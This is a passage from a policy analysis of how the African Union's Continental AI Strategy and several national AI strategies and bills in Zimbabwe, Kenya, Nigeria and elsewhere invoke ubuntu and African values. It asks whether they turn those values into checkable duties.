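Meanwhile, the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies was also working towards a continental strategy. The panel has ten expert members, and its secretariat is the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD. Yilma follows its thinking through three documents. In 2021, the secretariat proposed an African institute that would write principles for AI, but didn't mention African values. In 2023, it said that AI ethics should be based on "African values", without saying which ones. In its white paper of early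 2024, the panel called for advancing African value systems in AI ethics, and one of the paper's captions was "defining African AI ethics".

Under that caption, the panel recommended that governments work together to establish unified legal systems that clearly define AI ethics. This recommendation falls short of the caption, since such systems could define AI ethics entirely in the OECD's terms. The panel also told member states to "domesticate" the UNESCO Recommendation by writing it into national policy or law.

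Yilma thinks the two recommendations contradict each other unless UNESCO's text already embodies African ethics. But a country could follow both by adopting UNESCO's text as a minimum and adding duties of its own. The bigger problem is that nothing Yilma quotes from the white paper suggests what those duties would be.

### How the task disappeared

The Executive Council endorsed the Continental Strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. The strategy traces its origin to the ministers' request in Sharm El Sheikh and leaves out the task of defining African AI ethics. Yilma describes this as a retreat from the white paper's goal.

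Yilma says some national strategies are thin on ethics partly because digital ministries wrote them. That explanation fits the continental strategy less well. He says one of its drafters was Ndiaye, whom he cites among the writers who warn of a digital colonisation of Africa. He also cites Rachel Adams, whom the African Union thanks in the strategy's acknowledgments. AUDA-NEPAD, which had recently worked on the white paper, sat on the task force, and the African Commission sent a contributor. Yet the strategy's summary of Resolution 473 covers Charter rights, human control of AI and a planned study, but omits the request to consider African values.

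Haste is a more plausible explanation. The African Union Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and had a draft in May, and ministers endorsed the final text in July. They wanted it in time for United Nations negotiations that ended in September. According to Yilma and Wodajo, the Executive Council then asked member states to support implementation, lobby in those negotiations, and take part in global talks on AI governance. Diplomats on that schedule could use a list of shared priorities much more easily than an unresolved debate about what ubuntu means.

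UNESCO's support may also have mattered. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO, while the final version mentions only technical support. Both versions refer throughout to UNESCO's Recommendation and its tools for applying it, and drafters who depended on UNESCO's help had little reason to look for gaps in the Recommendation or the tools.

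### Two mentions of ubuntu

The word "ubuntu" appears twice in the text and tables of the final strategy. One mention is in a table that matches AI with Agenda 2063, the African Union's long-term development plan. One of the plan's seven aspirations is an Africa with a strong cultural identity, common heritage, values and ethics. The African Union lists "values such as Ubuntu" among the areas this covers, along with folklore, languages, film, music and religions.

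The next column calls for AI to respect and protect heritage, folklore, languages, theatre, film and so on. It repeats most of the items in the previous column and adds festivals, but it omits values such as ubuntu, so the row gives officials no task concerning those values.

The other mention is the bracketed example in the tenth action area. It appears under a heading on diversity, inclusivity and African culture and values, after the inclusion of women, migrants and people with disabilities. The other headings in that area cover human rights and dignity, the protection of children, and responsible, unbiased use of AI.

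Both mentions of ubuntu are outside the part of the strategy that sets out what to do. None of the eight guiding principles mentions it. A later list of objectives for 2030 repeats the commitment to principles that respect African culture and values, but leaves out ubuntu as an example. No section deals specifically with ethical principles either. The closest one covers gender equality, inclusion and diversity. Its main safeguard, which UNESCO already recommends, is to assess an AI system's effects on women and other groups before and after its introduction.

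The May draft also contains two mentions of ubuntu, with the same description of it. Between May and July, the drafters changed a good deal around that description:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups named alongside ubuntu | Women, people with disabilities and minorities | Women, migrants and people with disabilities |
| What foreign AI may undermine | "Democratic sovereignty" | "National sovereignty" |
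| AI surveillance | Recommends effective regulation, particularly where it hampers people defending rights | No such recommendation |
| Foreign models for regulation | Global best practice, with no examples | Names EU, Canadian and British texts |
| Ethics guidelines | None planned | Planned, with no author or date |

The African Union gives no reasons for these changes, and some may be routine editing. The final text still prohibits discrimination based on ethnic origin and lists unlawful surveillance as a risk. But the first three changes all removed wording that a government might find awkward. These removals matter more because the drafters kept the phrase that ranks the collective above the individual, and minorities and political dissidents have the most to fear from that value.

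### "Over individuality"

The strategy describes ubuntu as "collective community over individuality", which is close to Menkiti's radical communitarianism. Gyekye rejected that view, and South African judges have mostly avoided it. The strategy cites no philosopher or court for its description and does not mention the disagreement.

The phrase also fits badly with the strategy's commitment to human rights. One guiding principle is that AI systems in Africa "will always uphold human dignity" and will respect and promote every right in the African Charter and the Universal Declaration. Many of those rights exist to protect an individual when the community would prefer to override her.

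More charitably, "individuality" may mean self-absorption rather than individual rights. Ubuntu would then count against an app that isolates its users, but it wouldn't weaken anyone's right to privacy. The phrase is too short to rule this reading out. Another passage supports it, because the African Union lists damage to civil liberties under the heading "Risks to African Values". If civil liberties are African values, those values can't simply put the community first.

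An interior ministry that wanted to use AI to scan private messages for incitement before an election could quote the line on ubuntu and the strategy's concern that hate speech threatens societal cohesion. Opponents could quote the human rights principle and the warning about unlawful surveillance. They would have the better legal case, because the African Charter is a binding treaty and the line on ubuntu is an example in brackets in an executive summary. The line could still help the ministry politically by letting it present the surveillance as an expression of African values.

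The drafters could have used a better formula from the African Charter, which combines individual rights, peoples' rights and duties to family and society. One of those duties is to preserve and strengthen *positive* African cultural values in a spirit of tolerance, dialogue and consultation. That wording gives weight to community without ranking it above the individual, and every state that has joined the Charter has already accepted it.

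### The strategy's provisions and the test

The strategy could still contain a distinct requirement that doesn't use the word "ubuntu". These are the provisions most likely to qualify:

| Provision | Checkable duty on a named actor? | Missing from the OECD, UNESCO and EU texts? | Derived from an African value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to African values | No | Mostly not | In part |
| Local First | No | Yes, in its preference for local AI | Hardly; it rests on local needs |
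| Ethics guidelines | Barely | No | Unclear |
| Regional ethics board | In part | Yes | No |
| Transparency registers | Yes, for member states | In part | No |

The African Union groups three kinds of harm as risks to African values. Disinformation and hate speech may damage societal cohesion. Foreign technology, election manipulation and surveillance may damage democracy and human rights. AI systems may take indigenous knowledge, misrepresent it or leave it out.

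Only the third category has much to do with African traditions specifically. For instance, a model that gives farmers advice based entirely on foreign agriculture may lead young people to dismiss what their grandparents know about local soil. But the category describes dangers without assigning anyone a duty, and ends with a general call for policymakers, technologists and civil society to deal with them.

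Under the **Local First** principle, AI in Africa should primarily address African challenges with African solutions, build up local talent, and respect and preserve cultural values and customs. In *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*, CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, is enthusiastic about the principle. CIPIT thinks it moves control over the design and regulation of AI to Africa and treats cultural values as assets to preserve and apply. CIPIT also warns that the principle needs specific guidelines for each stage of an AI system's life.

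That warning is important because the principle as it stands gives nobody a duty. A health ministry that bought a foreign diagnostic tool without looking at a Kenyan one would not clearly have breached anything. A rule that made ministries consider local suppliers first would be easy to check, and none of the three international texts requires this. But the reasons the strategy gives are African needs for health care, food security, clean energy and water, and such needs could justify an industrial policy anywhere. The reference to customs is closer to an ethical reason, but it doesn't specify which customs deserve preserving, and some conflict with the strategy's promises to women.

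The plan for AI ethics guidelines is a single line, which calls for them to be adapted to the African context. Yilma accepts that this might mean guidelines that draw on indigenous ethics, but doubts that it does. The section on cooperation within Africa supports his doubt, because there the African Union proposes that countries exchange experience of ethical guidelines "that draw on international norms and standards". The guidelines could still become the natural place for a distinct requirement, such as the invented rule about lenders meeting an applicant's household.

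The **regional ethics board** is the most original of the proposals. This independent board would review applications from research groups seeking to develop new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. None of the three international texts requires research groups to apply to a regional board before starting work.

An outsider could check whether a group had applied to the board, but the strategy leaves out most of what would make applying a duty. It doesn't define "large-scale", specify whether applying is compulsory, or explain what happens if the board rejects an application. The board also seems to be modelled more on the committees that review medical research than on any African value. To make the review a distinct requirement, the African Union would have to tell the board to judge applications by an African value, perhaps by requiring applicants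 to show that affected communities had agreed to the project.

The board could also end up supervising mainly African researchers. According to the strategy, most African countries lack powerful computers, and a few other countries dominate AI development. The large systems that affect African societies most therefore come from companies elsewhere, and the African Union can't easily compel those companies to apply. A university team in Dakar or Nairobi would probably feel obliged to. Placing the burden on local researchers is hard to reconcile with Local First and with the board's purpose of protecting African societies.

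Member states would publish transparency registers listing the AI systems in use, the people those systems may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. This is probably the most useful provision for an ordinary citizen. The EU AI Act also requires a public database, but only for certain high-risk systems, and the African proposal would make incidents public too. The strategy justifies the registers on grounds of transparency alone. It could also have drawn on ubuntu, by arguing that people who share responsibility for each other need to know which AI systems are making decisions about their neighbours.

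### What "respect" asks for

Yilma also objects to the tenth action area because its ethical principles are meant to "respect" values such as ubuntu. He argues that the word means restraint and excludes positive steps. On this reading, the strategy treats AI as a threat to African values and gives those values no part in defining AI ethics.

Legal usage partly supports him. In human rights law, a duty to respect a right means not interfering with it, and lawyers use words such as "protect" and "fulfil" for duties to act. The drafters seem to have known the difference, since their human rights principle is to "respect and promote" rights.

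But the list that contains ubuntu is too loosely worded to support a strict reading of "respect". The same verb governs the inclusion of women and the protection of children, which both require action rather than restraint. Yilma's conclusion is stronger than this argument for it, because the strategy postpones defining African AI ethics regardless of what "respect" means.

Several writers read the strategy more favourably. Okolo and Raji think it prioritises values such as ubuntu. Turobov goes further and finds that African Union documents consistently reject imported ethics in favour of home-grown frameworks based on values. CIPIT writes that the strategy offers a firm framework for AI development rooted in African values and contexts.

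These descriptions match the African Union's ambitions. Phrases about African culture, African solutions and a "cultural renaissance" recur throughout the strategy, and its plans for African languages are more detailed than its plans for ethics. But the strategy mostly treats culture as something to preserve, digitise and promote, and very rarely as a source of rules about how to behave, which is what ubuntu would be.

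The strategy recommends UNESCO's impact assessment. The July version, unlike the May one, also lists the EU AI Act and its Canadian and British counterparts as examples of best practice to consider. The Canadian text was a bill that lapsed in January 2025. These references make it harder to defend the claim that African Union texts reject imported ethics. Turobov's summary of the 99 documents doesn't mention ubuntu.

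CIPIT calls ubuntu a key priority in discussions among African experts. It argues that national strategies must reflect the communal values that have guided African societies, but doesn't claim that the Continental Strategy already does so. On this reading, CIPIT and Yilma agree that most of the work is still to come, and differ mainly in how much credit they give the African Union for starting it.

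### What has been carried out

The African Union's AI strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, which covers 2025 and 2026 and is almost over, the Union planned to raise money, set up governance frameworks and create an advisory board on AI. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028.

The May draft of the African Union's strategy referred readers to an appendix with actions, targets, a schedule and costs. The final text has no such appendix and instead calls for the African Union Commission to develop a five-year implementation plan. In February 2025, AUDA-NEPAD released a Continental AI Roadmap as a "complementary resource" to the strategy. Yilma and Wodajo report that on governance it offers only high-level recommendations, so it is a poor substitute for a plan that assigns tasks and deadlines.

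**Funding.** The May draft gave the cost of regional programmes as "ZZZ million", a placeholder. The African Union removed the sentence in July. The draft scheduled two forums on financing responsible AI for early 2025 and for 2027, while the final text requires only that both take place between 2025 and 2030. The strategy also proposes a regional fund for responsible AI but gives no target for it.

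Neither the ethics board nor the guidelines have a deadline of their own. The closest thing to a new institution is the African AI Scientific Panel, which the African Union and almost all its member states endorsed when they signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a 2025 summit on AI in Africa. The panel, made up of experts from Africa and the diaspora, would promote research on the risks, opportunities and economic effects of AI. Yilma and Wodajo see little novelty in it, since United Nations members had agreed to create a similar panel the year before. Its job would also differ from the ethics board's, because it would advise governments rather than review applications to build AI systems.

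In September 2025, Turobov described meeting the strategy's near-term targets as a decisive test still to come. In December 2025, Yilma and Wodajo described the roadmap and the declaration as the main continental developments since the strategy. By then, the African Union was halfway through the first phase and had produced more new documents than new institutions. Work on the board or the guidelines may have advanced since.

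Turobov partly defends this record, arguing that the African Union treats its lack of capacity as a reason to act and uses ambitious policies to attract money and build new institutions. According to the African Union's own documents, about 590 million Africans lack electricity, and an ethics board has to compete with power lines for funds. That is a fair reason for slow progress, but it doesn't explain the absence of a budget, because a document meant to attract money should state how much is needed. Turobov also warns that ambition without institutions or enforcement can lead to confusion.

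### The African Commission's study

The African Commission has come closest to doing the work that the strategy postponed. In Resolution 473, it committed to having experts study AI, robotics and other new technologies in order to develop guidelines and norms. According to Yilma, the experts presented a draft at a workshop in May 2024 and consulted on it that autumn. The Commission published the draft in April 2025 and gave the public a month to comment.

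Ethics takes up about six pages, beginning on page 110. The experts write that Africans should incorporate values distinctive to their communities, even where those values differ from global AI ethics initiatives. They name interconnectedness, solidarity, communality and respect, and say that frameworks like ubuntu combine all four. This description is better than the Continental Strategy's because it doesn't set the community against the individual.

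The experts then say that the first step is to identify which values and principles belong in AI systems, and they leave that step to African states and "African stakeholders". Yilma objects that this passes the task to others. The objection is strong given the study's origins. In 2021 the Commission asked governments to consider African values and promised a study that would lead to norms, but four years later its experts told governments to start by identifying those values.

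The experts had some reason to be cautious. Eleven commissioners and a panel of experts can't settle what Wolof, Amhara and Zulu communities owe each other, and a single list of values from the Commission might repeat the strategy's mistake of presenting one contested reading as African. But the Commission didn't need a complete list. It could have taken one value and one kind of system, such as solidarity and credit scoring, and worked out what a lender would have to do differently. It also has an advantage over philosophers and digital ministries because it hears complaints under the Charter. It could use ubuntu to interpret the Charter's rights and duties, much as South African judges have done with their constitution.

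Yilma also notes that the draft addresses "African stakeholders." If that means companies, it leaves out the foreign ones that critics most often accuse of ignoring African values. A start-up in Lagos would have to build those values into its products, while an American company selling a competing product to the same customers would not. The Commission could correct this in the final study by asking states to apply the same rules to every system used in their territory, wherever its developers are.

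## National AI strategies outside South Africa since 2024

The African Union can't legislate for its members, so it urged them to "domesticate" the Continental Strategy. Any new duty based on ubuntu will probably have to come from a national government.

### How many countries have a strategy

The OECD's list from April 2026 is the most complete. It contains 17 countries with a national AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Mauritania, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Tunisia, Zambia and Zimbabwe. That is slightly under a third of the African Union's members. All 13 countries that Okolo and Raji counted in July 2025 are on it. The list includes Zimbabwe twice, and it classifies Lesotho both as having a strategy and as still writing one.

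Other counts are lower and hard to reconcile. Kenya launched its strategy in March 2025, and CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* describes it as the 16th African country to have one. A few months later the news site iAfrica counted only nine formal strategies, with nine more in preparation. The Point's *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape* reports a Carnegie Endowment count of 15 national documents (12 strategies and three policies). AlgeriaTech gives a figure of 16 for April 2026. The counts probably differ partly because researchers treat drafts and policies differently.

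Seventeen still seems the best figure for the number of African countries with a national AI strategy in late 2026. Libya's prime minister announced a strategy in June, but Libya was already on the OECD's list. Officials in Gabon were still reviewing a draft at the end of November. Adding South Africa's 2024 policy framework and Morocco's proposed AI law brings the number of countries with a strategy, policy or bill to 19. If AlgeriaTech is right that Namibia is preparing legislation, the total would be 20.

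### What the strategies take from African values

Most of these governments want to use AI for development. The Carnegie Endowment says national strategies concentrate on agriculture, government services and health. According to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025), many governments put ethics into policy documents but rarely turn it into binding rules.

| Strategy | Value or interest invoked, and where | What should follow, and who oversees it | International sources |
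|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2026–2030 | Ubuntu, in the governance pillar and one of three objectives | AI designed to promote social cohesion; a National AI Council and a proposed regulator | UNESCO's readiness assessment |
| Kenya, 2025–2030 | "National values" in the summary; Kenyan cultural values in the guiding principles | AI that preserves those values; government bodies give regulatory guidance | UNESCO's readiness assessment; the Continental Strategy |
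| Nigeria, 2025–2029 | Ethical and inclusive innovation, in the vision | National AI principles and a risk framework; a proposed regulator | OECD and UNESCO principles; a US risk framework |
| Zambia, 2024 | Ethics and oversight, as part of implementation | Sector groups monitor delivery; a National AI Council gives guidance | Continental Strategy; OECD and UNESCO texts |
| Egypt, updated 2025 | Arabic and digital sovereignty, in a language-model project | A national Arabic model for public services | OECD Principles |

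### Zimbabwe's ubuntu

Zimbabwe's national AI strategy is the clearest case of a government building its AI ethics on ubuntu. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the strategy in March 2026, five months after the cabinet approved it. iAfrica reports that the whole governance pillar is based on ubuntu, and explains ubuntu as placing collective well-being above individual or commercial interest. This explanation is close to the Continental Strategy's wording and raises the same worry about people who disagree with the majority.

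Ubuntu also appears in one of the three objectives of Zimbabwe's strategy, alongside the government's "heritage-based" education model. Ubuntu isn't one of the eight guiding principles, which MISA Zimbabwe's *Implications of Zimbabwe's National AI Strategy on Freedom of Expression* (2026) lists. Most of them, such as transparency, safety and non-discrimination, could come from the OECD or UNESCO. The last is a "local-first" approach, which resembles the African Union's principle of the same name.

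A planned regulatory framework comes closest to imposing a duty. According to iAfrica, it is meant to require that AI systems promote "social cohesion, shared humanity and collective well-being". This wording clearly derives from ubuntu, so it goes further than a mention in brackets. But the requirement applies to "AI systems" rather than to the companies or ministries that would have to comply, and an inspector couldn't check whether a loan-scoring program promotes shared humanity. UNESCO also already asks that AI promote peace and inclusiveness. As it stands, the requirement meets only the derivation part of the test for a distinct requirement.

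A narrower rule would do better. For example, if a ministry uses AI to decide which villages get subsidised fertiliser, the framework could require the ministry to hold a meeting in each village that loses its allocation, record the objections and publish its answer. Anyone could check whether the meeting took place.

Tashinga Magaya, a Zimbabwean specialist in AI governance, makes the same point in *Strategy Without Statute*, published by African Law Matters. She praises the ubuntu framing as "genuinely African and not derivative", but asks what the ubuntu remedy is for someone denied a loan because of a credit model. The strategy doesn't provide one. She suggests a statutory right to an explanation, based on ubuntu instead of European law.

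That right would help the applicant, but UNESCO already recommends that people be able to ask why an AI-informed decision was made. Zimbabwe could justify the right differently without changing what a lender has to do. To derive a new duty from ubuntu, Parliament would have to add something that individual rights leave out, such as a hearing for the relatives who depend on the loan.

Magaya also points out that nobody can enforce the strategy. It proposes a National Digital Regulatory Committee, but no Act of Parliament creates one. Anyone harmed by an algorithm must rely on the Cyber and Data Protection Act, in force since 2022, which has provisions on automated processing. The strategy also has no implementation budget. The OECD's *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) describes performance indicators, annual reviews and public dashboards, but Magaya found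 no dashboard tracking whether the government has delivered its first-phase commitments.

Zimbabwe invoked ubuntu in its AI strategy and Zambia did not, but the two countries have similar governing bodies, which suggests that these bodies depend little on ubuntu. Both have a national AI council for strategic guidance and technical working groups for each sector, and Zimbabwe also has an office to carry out its strategy. The OECD describes Zambia's strategy as aligned with African Union, UNESCO and OECD texts. The two governments may still run their councils differently.

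Zimbabwe's strategy also draws more on international work than some of the praise for it implies. The drafters used UNESCO's readiness assessment, which checks whether a country has the laws, skills and infrastructure to govern AI. iAfrica reasonably contrasts the strategy with ones that borrow from the European Union or the United States. Still, a strategy can express an African value and use an international method, and a ministry has little reason to reject a useful checklist because of its origin.

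#### Social cohesion and surveillance

MISA Zimbabwe, which campaigns for media freedom, worries about what the government might do in the name of national interest and sovereignty, terms the strategy doesn't define. The strategy proposes a National Reality Check Platform that would use AI to verify claims in the media and in government communications, but doesn't specify who would run it or what criteria it would use. It also proposes a centre that would use AI to detect cyber threats in real time, which requires continuous monitoring of networks and users.

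These plans would add to existing law. MISA Zimbabwe says the authorities have used a criminal provision on "false data messages" against journalists, and that a state monitoring centre operates under the president's office without judicial oversight.

MISA Zimbabwe doesn't blame ubuntu for any of this, and the strategy doesn't require censorship. But a mandate to promote social cohesion could make matters worse, because the police might argue that a platform protects cohesion when it hides a report of police violence. The journalist could answer that argument with Mokgoro's reading of ubuntu in *Makwanyane*, which tied it to each person's dignity, but not with the phrase "collective well-being" alone.

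In November 2026, Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a National AI Charter. *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter* (Whitehead, 2026) describes it as the framework of ethical principles that will guide the strategy. The charter would be a sensible place to say that ubuntu protects dissenters, but cabinet approval doesn't make the charter law, so a court or regulator would still need a statute to apply.

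### Kenya's national values

Kenya's approach is less philosophical. The executive summary of the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) describes a participatory process that "aligns with Kenya's national values and development goals". The process included town halls, focus groups, interviews and an online survey. The strategy has eight guiding principles. *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*, by the German development ministry (BMZ), which helped fund the work, reports that they call for AI to preserve Kenyan cultural values.

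"Preserve" is as weak as "respect" in the Continental Strategy, because neither word specifies what a company should do. Kenya has dozens of ethnic communities with different customs, so even a willing company would need to know whose values to preserve.

The phrase "national values" could have more practical effect in Kenya, because Article 10 of the constitution lists national values that bind state bodies whenever they make or implement policy. These include human dignity, social justice and the participation of the people, and Kenyan courts have struck down laws passed without adequate public participation. A ministry that introduced an AI system for welfare payments without consulting the public might therefore be challenged in court.

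That would be a real, checkable constraint, but it would come from the constitution, and the strategy adds nothing to it by repeating the phrase. Public participation is also a democratic value found on every continent. A judge could draw on *utu*, the Swahili counterpart of ubuntu, when deciding how much participation is enough, much as South African judges have drawn on ubuntu.

The strategy's summary states that "local communities will play a vital role" in making AI relevant to social problems, but that sentence gives them no right to be consulted and no procedure to use if they are not. The strategy assigns regulation to government, innovation to business, research to universities, and keeping adoption fair to civil society.

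The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) counts the eight principles among the strategy's "hits", as a bridge between the drafters' intentions and officials' actions, but says that Kenya lacks responsive regulation. The strategy isn't binding, as Inside Privacy's *Kenya's AI Strategy 2025–2030* notes, but it points towards later rules on oversight and on classifying AI systems by risk. Those rules would resemble the European approach more than anything in Kenyan ethics. The strategy's foreign supporters included the European Union, Britain, Canada and Germany, and the ministry thanked them for lessons on "global best practices".

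### Nigeria's ethical innovation

Nigeria published its final strategy in September 2025, after a 2024 draft. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) summarises the strategy's aim as making Nigeria a global leader in ethical and inclusive AI by 2029. According to Digital Watch's *Nigirian National AI Strategy (NAIS) 2024*, the draft's guiding principles begin with "responsible and ethical conduct", a phrase that is not specific to Nigeria or Africa.

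The Nigerian government's proposals are more concrete than its principles. IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation* lists four: national AI principles, a regulatory body, published guidelines for responsible development, and a framework for managing risk. The national principles were still to be written, so officials could include ideas from Yoruba, Igbo or Hausa ethics. The other three proposals have obvious models abroad. The bibliography of NITDA's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) includes the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards agency, as well as work by KPMG, PwC and McKinsey.

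The same document names about 150 contributors. At least 22 of them worked for Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Google, and four worked for UNESCO. Technology companies had a say in Nigeria's AI ethics, but it would be unfair to say they wrote it, because the list also includes dozens of academics from Nigerian universities. The list contains no traditional council or farmers' cooperative, though the drafters might have consulted people who live by communal values if they wanted those values in the strategy.

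Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, asked Nigerian lawyers what kind of regulation they wanted. Twenty-seven answered a questionnaire and seven more joined a focus group. They had limited confidence in Nigeria's institutions and preferred locally adapted rules to foreign ones. The sample is small, and the 27 volunteered from a WhatsApp group of about 400, so the results can't show what Nigerian lawyers in general think.

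Okoro and colleagues use "locally adapted" mostly to refer to practical differences, such as uneven infrastructure, informal data handling and regulators with little technical capacity. They write that "What works in Brussels might not be effective in Abuja". A rule can fail in Abuja because the regulator has no auditors, and hiring auditors would fix that without any reference to African ethics. They also cite Chatham House's criticism that the strategy has no binding obligations or compliance timelines.

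### French-speaking and North African strategies

English-language research tends to neglect French-speaking countries, some of which are still developing their AI plans. Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026) reports that Gabonese officials and development partners had reviewed a draft strategy by the end of November 2026. Gabon could still turn a local value into a duty before the text becomes final. Côte d'Ivoire has a 2025 AI strategy, according to the OECD, and is also preparing a digital strategy that runs to 2035. AI is one of seven priority pillars in that plan, according to Whitehead's *Côte d'Ivoire Unveils 2035 Digital Strategy With AI Among Seven Priority Pillars* (2026), so ethics would have to share a single pillar with other AI topics.

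Libya adopted an ethics charter together with its national AI strategy in June 2026. The strategy has 35 initiatives, according to Whitehead's *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030* (2026). Zimbabwe has now also separated ethics from planning. This gives ethics more room, but it can leave the principles in one document and the funding and deadlines in another. It is fairer to judge Libya on whether an Arab, Amazigh or Islamic idea gives a ministry something to do, such as an obligation on those who hold other people's data in trust, than on whether its charter mentions ubuntu.

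Egypt updated its national AI strategy in 2025. In September 2026 its planning minister described "intensive cooperation" with the OECD to formulate a national AI strategy, although *Egypt Begins OECD Work on a National AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that the country already had one in place. The resulting strategy is unlikely to depart far from the OECD Principles.

### Ethical claims and sovereignty claims

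Much of what governments call African values in AI concerns control: who owns the servers, where the data are, and which languages the software understands. Zimbabwe's information minister, Jenfan Muswere, separated values from control more carefully than most. Business Times' *Govt unveils national AI strategy* reports his three "core imperatives" as economic sovereignty and competitiveness, "cultural and social determination" (which includes ubuntu), and inclusive development.

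Some Zimbabweans merge self-reliance with Ubuntu. In *Digital Ubuntu*, Khabo treats a Shona and Ndebele slogan, meaning that a nation is built by its own citizens, as the anchor of Zimbabwe's AI strategy, and moves from there to "Ubuntu-based AI solutions". But the slogan is about self-reliance, while Ubuntu is about how people should treat each other, and a country that builds its own AI can still mistreat its citizens.

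Imagining that the foreign company in a case is local helps separate objections about sovereignty from objections about ethics, because only the ethical ones would remain. For example, a Harare firm could build a welfare system, train it on Zimbabwean data and run it on servers in Zimbabwe. If the system cut off a grandmother raising four orphans and no official would see her, every demand for sovereignty would have been met, yet few people would say she had been treated with ubuntu. A foreign system with a caseworker who listened to her would be better in this respect.

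The same exercise helps with the main arguments for local control:

- **Dependence.** iAfrica quotes Priya Vora, who runs the Digital Impact Alliance, on Africans' "warranted wariness" of relying on China and the United States. This is a sound political argument, and a government in Latin America could make it in the same words. It also coexists with competition between African states for foreign investment.
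- **Local data.** A cancer tool that developers trained on Western patients performed poorly on African populations until they retrained it, according to a study that Okoro and colleagues cite. Here the reason for local data is accuracy. Every ethical theory favours correct diagnoses.
- **Local storage.** Edrine Wanyama, writing for the digital rights group CIPESA, notes that Zimbabwe wants local data infrastructure instead of foreign storage, as well as governance grounded in ubuntu. The first doesn't follow from the second. MISA Zimbabwe fears that gathering government data on one national platform would make surveillance easier and give hackers a richer target.

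The summary of Kenya's AI strategy promises to safeguard "national interests" through data sovereignty, cybersecurity and ethical oversight. This treats ethical oversight as one of several ways to protect the state's interests, although such oversight should sometimes constrain the state. At the launch, the minister, William Kabogo, said that Kenyans would be "architects of our digital destiny", according to *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, from Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. Designing their own digital future would give Kenyans control over it, but would not ensure that the result is ethical.

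#### Language

Language projects are harder to classify. Egypt and Nigeria justify theirs mainly by usefulness and independence. The OECD describes Karnak, Egypt's Arabic language model, as an attempt to provide "sovereign digital infrastructure" for the government and local developers. Nigeria's Atlas covers the country's three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. Because matching the largest foreign models would cost too much, Nigeria focuses on good data and tools for fields such as farming and law.

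Kenya's strategy also plans language technology for Kenyan languages. Amol and Wanzare (2026) explain in *AI for eGovernance* that this matters because the government's eCitizen platform offers its more than 22,000 services mostly in English, often with only the page headings in Swahili. In interviews and a roundtable with 17 people, they heard of students who went to internet cafés for help with long loan applications and sometimes lost their funding because of hurried data entry there. A tax support officer said that more than half of the tax platform's traffic came from such cafés.

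Amol and Wanzare base their argument on access and inclusion, which UNESCO also supports. Ubuntu could add a relational view, in which a daughter filling in her father's tax return isn't necessarily a failure. A good system might let her do so safely under her own name instead of treating every helper as an intruder. That would require a rule about helpers, which translating the website would not provide.

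The best ethical case for sovereignty over technology comes from the African Charter, which forbids one people to dominate another. Control over technology can therefore itself be a moral question. But the Charter's rule protects peoples, while a national AI strategy usually gives control to a ministry. If Zimbabwe's Ndebele-speaking minority had no say over a national data platform, moving the servers from Virginia to Harare would not give that minority any more power over the data.

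### Bills, and what they leave out

A communal value would matter most if it were written into law, and African legislatures have considered several AI bills. Nigeria's has considered the most. Okolo and Raji report that four consolidated bills passed second reading in its House of Representatives on 3 December 2024. One of them, House Bill 942, would require AI to respect human values and rights, transparency, fairness, privacy and non-discrimination. It would also make developers and users accountable for the consequences of AI, require them to assess risks, and impose penalties.

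A court could enforce these duties, which makes the bill stronger than any strategy, but none of them is communal. Okolo and Raji criticise the bill because, unlike the OECD Principles, it has nothing on inclusive growth or sustainability, so it provides less for shared benefits than the international text does. In August 2026, Buza and Taha (2026) found that Nigeria still had no standalone AI law and was considering several proposals. A digital economy bill before Nigeria's National Assembly also has a part on the "ethical governance" of AI, which begins with a section on principles.

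Kenya's Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill of 2023 would set up a professional society and a licensing system. The first of its five principles, "public good", sounds communal, but the others are safety, privacy, accountability and inclusion. Okolo and Raji quote critics who found the bill's approach narrow and its enforcement weak. Ethiopia's draft law closely follows the European Union's, so it is unlikely to contain a communal duty.

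| Bill | Status | Closest provision to a communal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, House Bill 942 and three others | Second reading in December 2024; no AI law by August 2026 | Respect for "human values" |
| Kenya, Robotics and AI Society Bill | Pending in mid-2025 | "Public good" as a principle |

Okolo and Raji's accounts of these two texts mention no duty to consult a community, compensate a group or share the benefits of AI with the people whose data made it possible. Gbadegesin proposes some form of each through community review boards, shared ownership of data and models, and standards for benefit sharing. A legislature could adopt the review board almost unchanged. For example, a clause might require any company that trains a model on a community's farming records to get a board's written approval and pay an agreed share of its revenue into a local fund. Such a clause would pass the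 test if the legislature based it on ubuntu or a similar value, since a company could follow the OECD, UNESCO and EU texts without paying the community anything.

Zimbabwe's new AI fund will invest public money alongside private investors in certified AI start-ups, according to iAfrica. Its name suggests a share or portion in Shona and Ndebele, but the share goes to founders and investors.

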